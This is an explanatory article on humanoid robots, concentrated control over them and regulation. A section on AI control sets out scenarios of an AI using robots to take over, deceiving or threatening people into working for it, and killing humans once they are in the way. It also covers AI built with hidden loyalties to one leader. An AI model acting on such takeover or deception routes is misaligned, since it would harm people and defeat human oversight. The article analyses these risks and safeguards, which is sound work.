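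A robot that can stop a determined criminal must also be able to overpower most other people. When Musk announced Optimus in 2021, he said people would be able to run away from it and most likely overpower it. Tesla could not keep that limit in a robot designed to restrain people.

In October 2022, six robotics companies, including Agility, Boston Dynamics and Unitree, promised not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. Such promises bind only the companies that make them. In 2024, the Chinese army displayed a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back that looked like a Unitree model, and Unitree said it did not sell to the military.

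Other companies want military customers. Foundation, a San Francisco start-up, has promoted its Phantom humanoid for military work. But its co-founder has sued over his dismissal and unpaid wages, and the company also faces supplier lawsuits and questions about its government contracts, according to Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026). In China, UBTech won a contract in 2025 to supply humanoids for border crossings in Guangxi, where their planned jobs included guiding travellers and patrolling.

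Advertising can make these robots look more capable than they are. In October 2026 Unitree released a video of its H2-X humanoid fighting off an intruder and lifting a car off a trapped person. The video did not show whether someone was controlling the robot, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

Humanoids have little advantage over drones for killing people on a battlefield, since drones are cheaper, faster and already common. Humanoids would be more useful for searching buildings, guarding prisoners and controlling crowds. Governments now need many people for that work, and those people can refuse to do it.

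### Musk's "robot army"

On Tesla's earnings call in October 2025, Musk said he worried that shareholders could remove him after he had built an "enormous robot army". He wanted enough votes to have "a strong influence" over it, but few enough that shareholders could still fire him if he went insane. Two weeks later, shareholders approved a pay award that could raise his stake to about a quarter of the company.

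Musk was presumably talking about a large workforce, since he was asking for shareholders' votes and did not mention weapons. His concern is also partly reasonable, because if robots are dangerous in the wrong hands, their maker should care who might take over the company. But his solution depends on shareholders trusting his judgement, and they would find it hard to remove someone with a quarter of the votes. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of Tesla's largest outside investors, voted against the award partly because Tesla had done too little to reduce its dependence on one person.

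Tesla might still have influence over the robots after selling them. In 2017, it remotely increased the range of some cars in Florida to help their owners escape Hurricane Irma. The batteries had more capacity than the owners had paid to use, and Tesla could unlock the rest. A maker that can upgrade a robot remotely can also disable it or change what it will do.

Musk has already made a decision of this kind during a war. In 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to switch on its Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Musk, a private citizen, refused, which limited what Ukraine's military could do. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

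Musk would control few of today's humanoids, though, because Chinese companies make nearly all of them. The Chinese state has more influence over those companies than any shareholder has over Tesla. A US congressional commission reported in 2024 that China subsidised its robot makers and wanted two or three of them to become global leaders, according to The Washington Times. Chinese law also requires companies to support the country's intelligence services. A foreign government that bought Chinese humanoids for its hospitals and ports would have to trust the makers' software updates, as it would if it bought American robots.

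### Would rulers still need people's consent?

Rulers depend on workers to keep the economy running and on soldiers to enforce their orders, and either group can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but the coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. A ruler whose robots did both kinds of work would have less reason to fear strikes or disobedient soldiers.

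*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes the economic part of this argument by comparing AI with oil. Some governments funded by oil neglect their citizens' education and health because they do not need a productive population to pay taxes. If machines produced nearly everything, every government might be tempted to do the same.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warned that AI systems could be loyal to one leader instead of to the law, and that a developer could hide such loyalties from inspectors. Individual soldiers can object to an illegal order, but a million robots running the same software would probably all obey or all refuse.

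This danger would arrive long before there were a billion robots. The world's armed forces have between 20 million and 30 million members, which is 2 or 3 per cent of a billion. If the number of humanoids grew steadily to meet Musk's forecast, it would reach that range around the end of 2032. Seizing a capital city would take far fewer robots, although today's robots could not do it.

Several replies weaken the argument. Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, so strong institutions can keep a country democratic even when its government no longer needs much tax from wages. People would also keep their economic power as long as the robots needed human technicians, miners and chipmakers, and the last of those jobs may be hard to automate. Tyranny also doesn't require robots, since dictators have ruled with human soldiers for thousands of years.

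A billion robots would belong to many households and companies, and dozens of firms might make them, which could keep any one person from commanding them all. But a maker can update robots it does not own, and AgiBot and Unitree alone made most of the humanoids shipped in early 2026. Davidson and his co-authors recommend building AI systems that refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and using several suppliers for military AI. These measures would be much easier to introduce before governments bought the robots.

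### Could an AI take control of them?

An AI that wanted to take power from people would still need someone to repair power lines, deliver spare parts and run chip factories. If it killed or disabled the people who do this work, its own computers would soon stop. Some researchers therefore think that large numbers of robots would remove one of the last practical barriers to an AI takeover. One ending of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has AI systems cooperate with people while a robot economy grows, then kill them with biological weapons once humans are in the way.

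An AI might need far fewer than a billion robots to keep its computers and their supply chains going. Suppose this took the work of 1 per cent of today's 3.5 billion workers, and each robot did the work of 2.5 people. The AI would then need 14 million robots, which the world would have in 2032 on a steady path to Musk's forecast. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody has worked out how small such an economy could be.

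But an AI may not need to wait for robots. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI could pay, deceive or threaten people into doing physical work until it had a better way to get the work done. An AI could also do enormous harm without planning to survive, for example by helping a terrorist make a biological weapon. On this view, a shortage of robots provides little protection, because it would mainly prevent a takeover by an AI that planned carefully and wanted to keep running, and would not stop reckless systems or human misuse.

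People could stop most robots within a day by cutting off their electricity, because their batteries last only a few hours. This would no longer work once robots guarded and ran the power stations, and shutting the robots down would do serious harm if hospitals and farms had come to depend on them.

Musk says he takes this danger seriously. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. In Saudi Arabia in May 2025 he warned that if the technology went wrong, the future could resemble the film *The Terminator*, The Washington Times reported. In 2022 he proposed giving each robot a chip that nobody could alter remotely and that would halt the robot when anyone told it to stop. This would be a sensible protection against hackers and a rogue AI. The chip would have to do more than cut the power, though, because the robot would need working balance software to avoid falling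 over as it stopped.

### What the law covers

The European Union has enacted the most detailed rules so far. Its Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires makers to assess risks before sale and protect safety systems from tampering. ISO's draft may become the usual way to comply. Serbia's standards institute lists a European version of the draft as related to the regulation (ISS, 2026). If the EU formally adopts that version, authorities will presume that robots built to the standard meet the legal requirements it covers.

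The EU's AI Act regulates some uses of a robot's software. It bans systems that predict solely from someone's personality or profile whether they will commit a crime, and it restricts live face recognition by police in public places. Musk's robot escort for convicted criminals might avoid the ban, because it would respond to a past conviction and to what the person was doing.

The United States has no federal law specifically on the safety of humanoid robots. An injured person can sue the maker under state product liability law, usually by showing that the robot had a manufacturing defect, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. Such cases can be expensive for makers. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software, although the jury gave the driver most of the blame. With robots, the owner, the installer and a remote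 operator might also share responsibility. *Who Is Liable When an Autonomous Robot Makes a Dangerous Decision?* (Singh, 2026) recommends dividing responsibility among manufacturers, operators and regulators. The risk of being sued gives makers a reason to be careful, but lawsuits begin after someone has been hurt.

China is moving fastest on rules written for humanoids. The ethics standard is one of nine mandatory standards that its industry ministry proposed in December 2026, and the others include rules on electrical safety, data recording and sensitive personal data. Each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an ethics incident to whoever was responsible. The same identifier could help the state track robots and their owners. In August the ministry had proposed writing at least 100 standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating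 at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

Regional differences in robot certification could make it harder to sell the same robot everywhere. According to Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations*, North American certification focuses on the workplace where a robot is used, while China's system also assesses the robot's intelligence.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | What it covers | What it leaves out |
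|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | Self-balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Homes, military use, robots steered entirely by remote control |
| ISO 13482 revision | Proposed | Risk assessment for personal care robots | Limits and test methods |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Safety of machines before sale | Machines designed for the military or police |
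| EU AI Act | Bans in force, most duties for high-risk systems still to come | Certain uses of AI, including some by police | Military use |
| US product liability | In force in every state | Compensation for injuries | Approval before sale |
| Chinese mandatory standards | Nine proposed, open for comment until 9 December | Safety, data, identification and ethics | Detailed requirements, still to be written |

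None of these rules limits how many robots one company may control through software updates, or requires anyone else to approve an update that changes what millions of them do. Competition authorities can act against a company that dominates a market, but they look mainly at prices and rivals. A company that made a modest share of a billion robots could comply with competition law and still control more robots than any army has soldiers.
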